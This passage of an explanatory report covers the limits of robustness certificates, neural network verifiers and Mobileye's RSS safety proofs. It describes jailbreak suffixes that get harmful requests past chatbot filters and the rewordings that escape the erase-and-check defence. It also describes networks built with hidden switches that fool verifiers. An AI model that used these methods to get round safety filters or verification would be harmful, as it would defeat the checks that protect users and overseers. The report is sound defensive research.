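Even a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer can have valid certificates. In Cullen and colleagues' version, the classifier picks one class with probability 0.75 for every image, and with σ = 0.5 the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34.

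An altered image can have a certificate too. Suppose an attacker moves the photograph of the stop sign by 2.5, to a point where the classifier labels noisy copies "speed limit" with probability p = 0.99. The system reports "speed limit" with a certified radius of 1.16. The radius is correct, but it makes the wrong label look more trustworthy. Altered images may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to the boundary between two classes, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

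Cullen and colleagues warn that published certificates can help attackers, since each one marks out a region where no successful alteration exists. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction matters most when the attacker has no copy of the model, because anyone with a copy can compute the certificates. It also makes certificates awkward to use in public marketing. A vendor could publish the certified accuracy and keep the certificates for individual inputs private, but customers would then have to trust the vendor's testing.

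### Changes outside the radius

A certificate covers only the kind of change that its distance measure describes. A sticker on the stop sign might fill a square of 20 by 20 pixels, less than 1% of the photograph, and change each colour value there by half the scale. The altered photograph would be at a distance of about 17 from the original, or 15 times the radius in the smoothing example. Researchers have used real stickers to make classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Rotating or shifting the picture can also take it far outside the radius without changing what it shows.

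A certificate for one measure of distance can be almost worthless under another. If an attacker may change every value in a 224 by 224 image by up to two grey levels, which few people would notice, the Euclidean distance can reach 3.0, well beyond a certified radius of 1.16. In the general conversion given by Cullen and colleagues, a certified Euclidean radius of R for an image with n values guarantees protection only up to R/√n when the limit applies to each value separately.

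Some attacks leave the input unchanged and instead corrupt the training data, plant a hidden trigger in the model or steal the model. Researchers have adapted smoothing to a few of these. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes a way to certify a classifier against an attacker who flips some of the labels in its training data. He calls the method "provably robust to input manipulations" in his first sentence and narrows this to label-flipping in the next. Quoting only the first sentence would greatly overstate what the method proves.

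Even for the changes a certificate covers, its radius means little without some knowledge of the data. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 around an image could include all the other images in one dataset and none in another.

### The case for certifying anyway

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that a company with a "guaranteed" model will neglect its other defences. They acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to cause enough complacency to cancel the benefit. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and the technology has had few users so far.

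Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues made the opposite case. They proposed a system that answers only when it can certify the answer to a radius ε, and otherwise rejects the input or passes it to a person. They proved that if no attacker can move an input by more than ε, every answer the system gives is the one it would have given for the original input. The proof is short. The original must lie within ε of the altered input, and the certificate shows that the answer is the same everywhere within ε of the altered input.

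The certified "speed limit" example is consistent with this, because that attacker moved the photograph by 2.5, beyond the certified radius of 1.16. The two papers largely agree on the mathematics, and Cullen and colleagues also accept that an attacker confined to the certified radius can't change the answer. The papers differ on whether a defender can rely on the attacker staying within it. That seems hard in practice, because a company can't control what somebody sticks on a road sign, even if it can control how much noise its own cameras add.

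Rejecting inputs also has drawbacks. Based on the ImageNet results at a radius of 0.5, the system would reject or misclassify about 36% of ordinary images. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit the check by making the system reject good inputs.

Mangal and colleagues admit that real attackers don't keep to distance limits. They defend the limits as a minimum requirement, since a model that fails on invisible changes will hardly withstand visible ones. Researchers can also certify a model against some other changes, such as rotations within a range of angles. They can't certify it against every change that "looks the same" to people, because nobody can write that down as a precise condition. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could try to fool both.

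They also argue that accuracy and certification don't have to conflict. If the classes are far enough apart, some Lipschitz function classifies every input correctly, and its classifications are easy to certify. Finding that function through training is harder. When Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14, its ordinary accuracy fell from 57% to 41%.

These are good reasons to study certificates and use them in testing, but they don't justify calling a certified product secure. Later work is more explicit about this. Brau and colleagues state in their 2026 tutorial that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certifying correctness would require access to the truth while the system is running, and they write that "no current paradigm comes close".

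### Language models

Certificates are harder to apply to text. Nobody can add Gaussian noise to a word, and a sentence can grow or shrink. The Lipschitz approach also runs into trouble with attention, the mechanism in language models that relates the words of a text to one another. In an attention layer the input helps to set the weights that the layer then applies to it, so there is no fixed limit on the effect of a small change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that this approach has certified at radii comparable to those of other image classifiers. (Smoothing treats the network as a black box and can certify transformers that classify images.)

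One solution is to count edits. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues that certifies text classifiers against a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Like other Lipschitz methods, it needs only one run of the network.

A small edit to a text can reverse its meaning. "I would now recommend this hotel" and "I would not recommend this hotel" differ by one letter. If a classifier is certified to keep its rating of the first review after any one-character edit, it must give the second review the same rating, so at least one of the ratings will be wrong. The assumption that inputs with different correct answers are far apart is usually reasonable for photographs, but it fails for text like this.

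Chatbots pose a further problem because they don't choose from a fixed list of answers. A developer has to decide what should stay the same when the prompt changes, such as whether a safety filter blocks it. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind, called erase-and-check, against attackers who add a string of gibberish to a harmful request to get it past a chatbot's safeguards. In its simplest form, the defence removes the last token (a word or part of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a maximum of, say, 20. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens at the end, one of these versions is the original request, so the defence blocks the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged that request on its own.

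The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages. It also depends on the filter, because a harmful request that the filter misses in plain form will still get through. The method is more likely to block harmless prompts too, since each shortened version is another chance for a false alarm. Extending the guarantee to 20 added tokens scattered anywhere in a 100-token prompt would mean checking more than 10²⁰ versions. A developer could truthfully call the simple version "certified against added endings of up to 20 tokens", but "certified against jailbreaks" would overstate the guarantee.

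### How researchers and funders use the words

Researchers tend to use "provable" and "certified" accurately but without stating every condition. Cohen and colleagues' abstract reports "a provable top-1 accuracy of 59%" on ImageNet for changes smaller than 57/255. That sentence gives the size and type of change but omits the failure probability, which a specialist would know to expect but a manager choosing a product might not. Hu and colleagues call guarantees that don't depend on random draws "deterministic", which distinguishes them from probabilistic guarantees for readers who know the term.

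The Swiss government supported Sun and colleagues' work through a grant with a broader title, "Certified Safe, Fair and Robust Artificial Intelligence". Their certificates cover robustness to small changes in images, not fairness or safety in general. The grant's title describes the aims of a larger project, so it isn't a false claim about a system, but it shows how easily people can apply "certified" to properties that nobody has proved.

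There is little evidence that certified defenses are used commercially. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "certified defenses are not widely adopted", and Cullen and colleagues found in 2025 that certification research was still at a low level of technological readiness. The AI security company Gray Swan has a web page for Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's 2019 paper *Randomized Smoothing*, but the page only directs readers to the original and contains no claim about a product.

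## Neural network verifiers and the networks that are deployed

A robustness certificate covers only one property, which is that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer. Neural network verifiers are programs that can check this property and many others. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in the set. The verifier returns "proved", "unknown" or a counterexample, meaning an input from the set whose output lacks the property. "Unknown" often means that the verifier ran out of time.

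Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" covers more inputs than anyone could run, so users have to trust the verifier. That trust is sometimes misplaced, either because the verifier has a bug or because the network as defined mathematically behaves differently from the one that runs on a computer.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Many verifiers start with a quick search for a counterexample, using the same methods as an attacker. If they find none, they try to prove the property, often with bound propagation. Bound propagation alone could not certify the answer of the tiny network with inputs x and y, because its lower bound on the score was −0.1 when the true minimum was 0.1.

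Verifiers can solve this by splitting the problem into pieces. Suppose the verifier cuts the range of x, from 0.5 to 0.7, into four equal pieces. In the first piece x lies between 0.5 and 0.55, so a is at least 0.8, b is at most 0.25, and the score is at least 0.8 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.05. The other three pieces give the same bound. The score is therefore positive on the whole range, and the verifier can report "proved". Verifiers can also split on neurons, as exact methods do, but the number of pieces grows quickly, which is why verifiers run out of time on hard problems.

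### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tested verifiers on the ACAS Xu networks since 2017. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the experimental version used in these tests consists of 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories (a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn), and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

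One standard property requires that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one. The formal version replaces "directly ahead" and "towards" with ranges for the five inputs. A proof shows that no combination of inputs in those ranges produces that advisory.

The property rules out one obviously dangerous answer, but a turn in the wrong direction would also satisfy it. The proof also does not show that the sensors measured the other aircraft correctly, that the aircraft turned when told to, or that a series of advisories keeps the two apart. Proving the last of these requires a model of how aircraft move, which a separate proof for the related ACAS X system includes.

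The ACAS Xu networks are still part of the field's annual competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Verifiers had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. The original attempts at some of these problems took days or never finished.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most proofs about networks treat numbers as exact, but computers round. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the whole number between them. The result of a three-number sum can therefore depend on the order:

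(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216 and the 1 disappears. With 64-bit arithmetic, both lines give 1. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order in which it adds them can depend on the chip, the software and how many inputs the network processes at once.

Jia and Rinard (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020) were the first to exploit floating-point error in verified networks systematically. They took 32 images from each of two standard datasets, all declared robust by a verifier called MIPVerify. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched nearby for an image that the running network would classify differently. They tested five ways of computing the same network and succeeded in 82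 of 320 cases. One of the five, a faster method with larger rounding errors, succeeded in 32 of its 64 cases.

Those darkened images were deliberate borderline cases, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022, *Getting a-Round Guarantees*) found failures on unaltered test images. In their attack, they changed each image gradually until a small digit classifier's answer flipped, then had a verifier check whether the answer for the original image was robust to changes of that size. No verifier should have been able to prove this, but one did for 1,531 of 9,671 images (16%) on an ordinarily trained network. β-CROWN, a leading bound-propagation tool, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a much simpler network. With randomised smoothing, the attack succeeded on up to 21% of images, although the stated failure probability was 0.1%.

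Many of these violations may be tiny. The researchers used ordinary rounded arithmetic to measure how far they had moved each image, so some altered images may lie just outside the certified radius. For simple linear classifiers, the highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the distance instead. They didn't apply this stricter test to neural networks. In one of their examples, the radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place. An error that small still invalidates the formal guarantee, though it would hardly matter for recognizing a road sign.

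*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides more reassuring evidence about ordinary networks. Murray tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic never rounds. Murray searched around every certified test image for three ordinary image classifiers and found no failure within the standard radius. Murray did find failures around specially constructed images, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

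Murray then altered the networks so that very large numbers inside them cancelled out. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a computer the rounding errors become enormous. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two classifiers, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

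The certifier's developers had said that their guarantee assumes the network uses exact arithmetic. No ordinary deployed network does, so the guarantee would not apply for anyone who relied on those certificates in deployment.

### Networks that change when deployed

Many verifiers account for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a deployed network's output can still fall outside these bounds. For example, suppose a network sums 1, a very large number and the negative of that large number. A verifier that cancels the two large numbers before adding 1 does no rounding, so it reports a range containing only the exact answer, 1. A deployed network that adds 1 to the large number first loses the 1 to rounding and outputs 0.

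If the verifier uses the same order as that network, it must round 16,777,217 both up and down, and its final range is 0 to 2, which covers both results. Interval methods are therefore sound for a deployed network when they follow its exact order of operations and rounding rules, but many deployments don't have a fixed order.

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues built hidden switches into a digit classifier to change its answers in certain computing environments. One version classified 98% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit. Another got 98% right when a graphics processor handled ten images at once, but 0.1% when it handled them one at a time.

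Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed the switch that reacts to numerical precision. Of the three switches that react to the order of operations, all ten missed the hardest to detect and caught the easiest, which depended on how many images the processor handled at once. Six missed the third, and the researchers attribute the other four detections to luck.

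Someone has to insert the switch into these networks on purpose, and needs control over the weights and some knowledge of the computer the network will run on. The hardest switch did not go off in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. Nothing in this work suggests that ordinary training would produce such a network. The risk is more realistic for a company that uses a verifier to screen networks from suppliers it doesn't trust, a case Jia and Rinard had already raised.

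### Closing the numerical gap

Claiming slightly less than the verifier proved, such as a radius of 0.09999 instead of 0.1, is an unreliable fix because nobody knows in advance how large the margin should be. In an extreme example with very large inputs, Jin and colleagues found rounding errors of around 1,000 in the radius. Calculating the radius with careful upward and downward rounding worked better, and reduced the success rate of their attacks on random linear classifiers from about 50% to zero.

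Murray proves a limit on how far rounding can move the running network's outputs, then requires a larger lead for the winning class. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had disproved, and on most of the tested networks it certified nearly as many images as before. A computer has checked the theory, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

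Developers could also restrict the network's values to multiples of a fixed step, a method called quantisation, which can eliminate the rounding error. Verifiers then have to analyse the quantised network, because a proof about the original may not carry over. Szász and colleagues suggest making the hardware, software and order of operations predictable, so that the verifier can follow exactly the same calculation as the deployed network.

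General software verifiers can check the code that runs a network, including how it rounds numbers, but they often fail to finish. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such tools on 912 problems. One of them, ESBMC in its basic setup, gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

Jia and Rinard suggest that developers state which implementations their verifier's results cover, which would take much less effort. Buyers could then check whether the results apply to the implementation they use, though this wouldn't make any network safer.

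### SoundnessBench

Verifiers also contain ordinary implementation errors. In the 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou appeared to prove every property in a set of tests on vision transformers, and no other tool could find a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench* that the results later turned out to be unsound. They built a set of tests with known answers because comparing tools can't expose a false proof when no tool can find a counterexample.

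For each of 26 small networks, the researchers picked ten random inputs and placed a counterexample close to each one. They trained the network to give a wrong answer at the counterexample, by a slim margin, while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. Then they attacked the trained networks much harder, with up to 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and discarded any counterexample if the attacks found a wrong answer in its neighbourhood. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained. They also added ten ordinary inputs per network so that verifier developers couldn't assume every property was false.

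Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each "proved" up to 10 of the 206 false properties, depending on how they split the problem. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29. The 2024 version and PyRAT, a French tool, made no such mistakes, though neither could handle the transformers. A tool can also avoid mistakes by proving very little. On the type of network where α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made their errors, PyRAT and the newer Marabou proved no properties for the ordinary inputs either.

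The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in a library that both use. Some image networks average the values in a small square, move the square along and average again. The library calculated as if the square always moved by exactly its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because verifiers can share code, two that agree may not provide independent confirmation. The cause of Marabou's errors was still unknown when the paper came out.

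Huan Zhang, a co-author of the paper, also advises the α,β-CROWN team, so the tool's own developers had a part in publishing its fault.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, held in July. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for an "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong result. Under this scoring, a tool gains points on average by answering whenever it has more than a 94% chance of being right, which is a strict threshold for a contest but a low one for a proof.

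| Tool, in order of score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
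| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The table covers the main track's 3,373 problems. The 13 tools gave 1,135 wrong results, 955 of them from Agate, whose developer says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The organisers' count includes missing counterexamples and doesn't show how many were false proofs, which are much more dangerous to a user.

Some false proofs may also have gone unnoticed. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. A few benchmarks, however, including a version of SoundnessBench, have planted counterexamples or known answers.

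SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports "proved" if the range it finds contains no violation, which is not a proof in the strict sense. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited the tool with 204 proofs.

Rounding also complicates scoring in verifier competitions. Previous competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still got full points, but the organisers didn't penalise another tool that had reported a proof.

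AI wrote most of Vibecheck, the verifier that finished second, less than 3% behind the winner. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its record of no wrong results is impressive, but users still have to trust its code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

The 2025 competition was smaller. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered, one of which withdrew, and that there were 25 sets of problems, compared with 30 in 2026. Both competitions used the same points system for right and wrong answers, and α,β-CROWN won both.

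### How far this is from frontier models

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged in size from about 100 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier that the competition had already used in 2022 and 2025.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Two other sets of problems include networks with 67 and 68 million parameters, but only two and five inputs. Much smaller image classifiers can be harder. When researchers ran α,β-CROWN on six such classifiers for up to 1,000 seconds per problem, it failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems, and it timed out on 14% of the problems for one classifier.

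Leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The gap is much wider for transformers. The two vision transformers in the competition had at most 76,000 parameters, and Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many. They classified only about 60% of small images correctly.

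Lipschitz certification has reached image classifiers with a billion parameters, but it needs purpose-built networks and proves only robustness.

One set of problems in the competition does involve language. It includes a classifier that should recognise when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings, converted them into numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof shows that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, but a rewording that nobody generated could fall outside the box.

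## Safety proofs for self-driving cars and aircraft

Neural network verifiers check what a network computes. Whether a car hits anything also depends on its brakes, the road surface and other drivers, so a safety proof for a vehicle needs a mathematical description of its surroundings. (Researchers who want similar proofs for advanced AI call this a world model.)

The best-known proof of this kind concerns Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of chips and software for driver assistance. Mobileye published RSS in 2017, the year Intel bought the company, and has since used it to persuade carmakers, investors and governments that self-driving cars can be safe.

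The argument for safety proofs starts from the limits of road testing. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate that human driving causes about one fatality per million hours, and they assume that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after every software update. A proof that the car's decisions are safe would make most of that driving unnecessary.

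### The following distance

Under the first rule of RSS, a car must stay far enough behind the car in front to stop if that car brakes hard. The minimum distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating at a rate a during that time, and then brakes at only b_r. The front car brakes at up to b_f. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

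Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8. The rear car travels 21.5 metres before it starts braking, reaches 23 metres per second, and needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 62.6 metres, compared with 40 metres under the two-second rule that many drivers learn.

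If rain cuts the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the minimum safe distance rises to 84.7 metres. A car whose software still assumed 4 would keep only 62.6 metres and, in the worst case, would hit the stationary car in front at 11.5 metres per second, or 41 km/h. The formula would still be valid, but its condition on the rear car's braking would not be met. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the four values to regulators and note that they can differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

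### What "never cause an accident" means

Similar formulas cover sideways distance, junctions and pedestrians. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. From then on, each car must make a "proper response". When one car follows another, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder after the response time, and the front car must brake no harder than b_f. The proof shows that if both cars respond properly, they won't collide.

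RSS then defines a car as responsible for a crash if it did not respond properly, so the promise that an RSS car will "never *cause* an accident" is partly true by definition. Suppose the front car in the example has very good tyres and brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops in 20 metres, and the car behind, braking at its permitted minimum, runs into it at about 23 km/h. Under RSS the front car is to blame, because it braked harder than the limit, b_f. Most people would blame the car behind, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the principle that if someone hits you from behind, it is not your fault. Regulators could avoid this result by setting b_f at 10, which would add 5 metres to every following distance at that speed.

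The paper acknowledges that the limits describe reasonable behaviour, not what is physically possible, and that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the cars beside it swerve into it. The rules for pedestrians also assume reasonable behaviour. If someone waiting at a red light steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, so it can drive past people waiting at a crossing at normal speed.

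The proof also assumes that the car's sensors locate everything correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim a "100% guarantee" only for the planning software, and treat sensing errors probabilistically. They aim for one fatality per billion hours and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to check this. That amount is enough only if the car combines sensing systems that fail independently. If two such systems each make a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A storm that affected both systems at once would make joint failures far more common than that.

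Later work states the conditions more explicitly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, says that ensuring future safety is impossible without assumptions about other vehicles. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that, in a model of the physics, every controller that stays within a set of RSS-based limits avoids collisions. It says the car must still detect while driving whether the proof applies.

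### How Mobileye described it

Mobileye's public claims were often stronger than the paper. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance published a copy of what appears to be the launch announcement, titled *Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) said that in a "Safe State" there is "no risk that the AV will cause an accident", even if other drivers are reckless. This is true only in the paper's special sense of "cause". But Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, publicly stated the main caveat. Highways Magazine quoted him as saying that "self-driving cars cannot avoid accidents due to actions beyond their control".

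Some critics thought RSS was mainly a way for manufacturers to avoid liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding. RSS does not let a car hit a vehicle that is blocking a junction just because the light is green, and it lets the car break traffic laws to escape a collision. He challenged critics to find a crash where RSS and common sense would assign blame differently, and said Mobileye had found none in a US government study of 6 million crashes, which sorted 99.4% of them into 37 scenarios. The case of the hard-braking front car looks like such a crash, at least with the values used here. The study could only test whether RSS assigns blame sensibly, not how many of those crashes an RSS car would have avoided. Shashua also wrote that he wanted RSS to become a formal "seal of safety", and that he believed properly engineered self-driving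 cars could cause 1,000 times fewer collisions than human drivers.

In 2018, Shashua described the guarantee more precisely to engineers. The abstract of his conference keynote, *The Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Formal Model toward Safety Guarantees*, limits it to errors in planning. That May, he told reporters that without such a model "autonomous cars will remain a science project", according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). The article also reported that Mobileye was working with regulators to make RSS an industry standard. In an editorial, Intel (2019) described RSS as a digital version of the unwritten "social contract" among careful drivers.

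The boldest wording is in Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, a fact sheet for industry and governments from 2019 or later. It says that because RSS "can be proved correct", "testing is needed only to ensure the implementation matches the specification". That may be fair for the planning software, but the sentence omits sensing and the choice of braking values. The fact sheet also promises safety testing without "millions of miles of driving", yet the 2017 paper's 100,000 hours of recorded driving come to about three million miles at the average speed that paper implies. The fact sheet overextends a true guarantee. It also links to a follow-up paper as "Vision Zero: on a Provable Method for Eliminating Roadway Accidents", which Mobileye's website lists as "Can Roadway Accidents be Eliminated".

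Mobileye used more careful language with investors. Its October 2022 share prospectus called RSS a "formal, explicit" model that relies on "plausible-worst-case assumptions" about other road users, and listed it as one of the five pillars of the company's technology. A few months later, Mobileye's public blog post *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) called it "open, comprehensive, and verifiable". Mobileye's annual report for 2025 says that RSS keeps the car's decisions in line with a "formally proven model for safe driving decisions". The report mentions the assumptions elsewhere and no longer lists RSS among the five pillars, though it still calls RSS a key component of the company's safety model. Mobileye may have been more careful with investors because companies can be sued for misleading them.

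"Formally proven model" is literally true, but easy to misread. The proof concerns the model, and a buyer may think it concerns the car.

### Ice, hills and better brakes

The most detailed examination of the formula, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), had funding from Intel, where Jack Weast worked. It confirmed the formula for common situations but found an error in a less common one.

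The formula compares where the two cars stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is safely behind. If the braking values in the earlier example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, the formula gives a minimum distance of 4.6 metres, but the cars will collide unless the gap is at least 9.6 metres. The 2017 proof assumes that the front car can brake harder, but the stated formula omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues published an extended formula for these cases. The fault matters less if regulators choose cautious values, because they will then usually assume that the front car brakes harder.

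A harder problem is that nobody knows the right values at any given moment. The rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. A driver may have fitted better tyres or brakes to the car in front. A downhill slope lengthens the stopping distance, and so does a bend, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn. Two cars on the same snowy road can have different grip if one is in a cleared track and the other is slightly to the side, on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated the distances needed at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. In this selection from their results, the front car brakes at 0.7–1.0 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity:

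| Rear car's braking | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4–0.5 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 695.3 m |

A car that always allowed for ice would leave a gap of almost 700 metres on a dry summer road, so nobody would buy it. Assuming more grip would shorten the gap, but Koopman and colleagues argue that using a value that is only usually right "simply buries the problem". Even 700 metres might not be enough if two cars were crossing an icy valley, because the first could slide up the far side and then back down into the second.

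One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as a flat dry motorway or a steep hill with ice patches, and prove a safe distance for each. The car then uses evidence such as temperature, maps and recent rain to classify the current conditions. The proof for each set still holds, so all the uncertainty is in the classification, and engineers can estimate how often that is wrong. This approach would be a good basis for an honest label, because a company could state both the proved distance and the probability that the car has misclassified the conditions.

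Mobileye's software similarly lets carmakers set response parameters for weather, road type, geography and local regulations, according to the company's annual report. This answers the objection that one distance can't suit every road. But the strength of the guarantee in a particular car can then depend on settings the carmaker chose, which a driver has no obvious way to find out.

### Standards and products

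The fact sheet lists several early supporters of RSS, including the Chinese technology company Baidu, which added an open-source version to its self-driving software, and the French car supplier Valeo. In 2019, an industry alliance in China approved a standard that uses RSS as the basis for defining minimum distances, dangerous situations and proper responses.

The main international standard, IEEE 2846, is more modest. It was developed for the engineering association IEEE by a working group of about 30 organisations that Mobileye says it leads. IEEE published the standard in 2022, although Mobileye's web page on RSS still described it as "forthcoming" in August 2026. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. These assumptions are the part of RSS that a company most needs to disclose. The standard does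 not set values for them, require the use of RSS or certify that any car is safe.

The chipmaker NVIDIA announced a competing system, Safety Force Field, in March 2019. It assigns each road user a safety procedure, such as braking in lane, and calculates the space each would need to complete it. A car must act before those spaces overlap. NVIDIA's central claim, much like Mobileye's, was that a car that follows the rule will not cause a dangerous situation or make one worse. Like RSS, the system depends on correct sensing and on the assumed abilities of other vehicles. Mobileye responded with an editorial, "Innovation Requires Originality", which accused NVIDIA of copying RSS.

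Few cars on the road use RSS to make decisions without human supervision. Mobileye's chips are in more than 230 million vehicles, but most of these have basic driver assistance, and the company's annual report does not mention RSS in its description of that product. Of the products already on sale, the report describes only SuperVision as using RSS. SuperVision can steer and change lanes while the driver watches the road, and Mobileye had delivered over 350,000 of these systems by the end of 2025. Its driverless system, which will have no driver to step in if the software misjudges a wet road, is still in testing. *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company plans to start in one US city.

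### A different use of proof in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. (The small ACAS Xu networks used to test verifiers are based on a version for drones.) When another aircraft comes too close, the version for large aircraft tells the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. It looks up its advice in a huge table that a computer calculated in advance.

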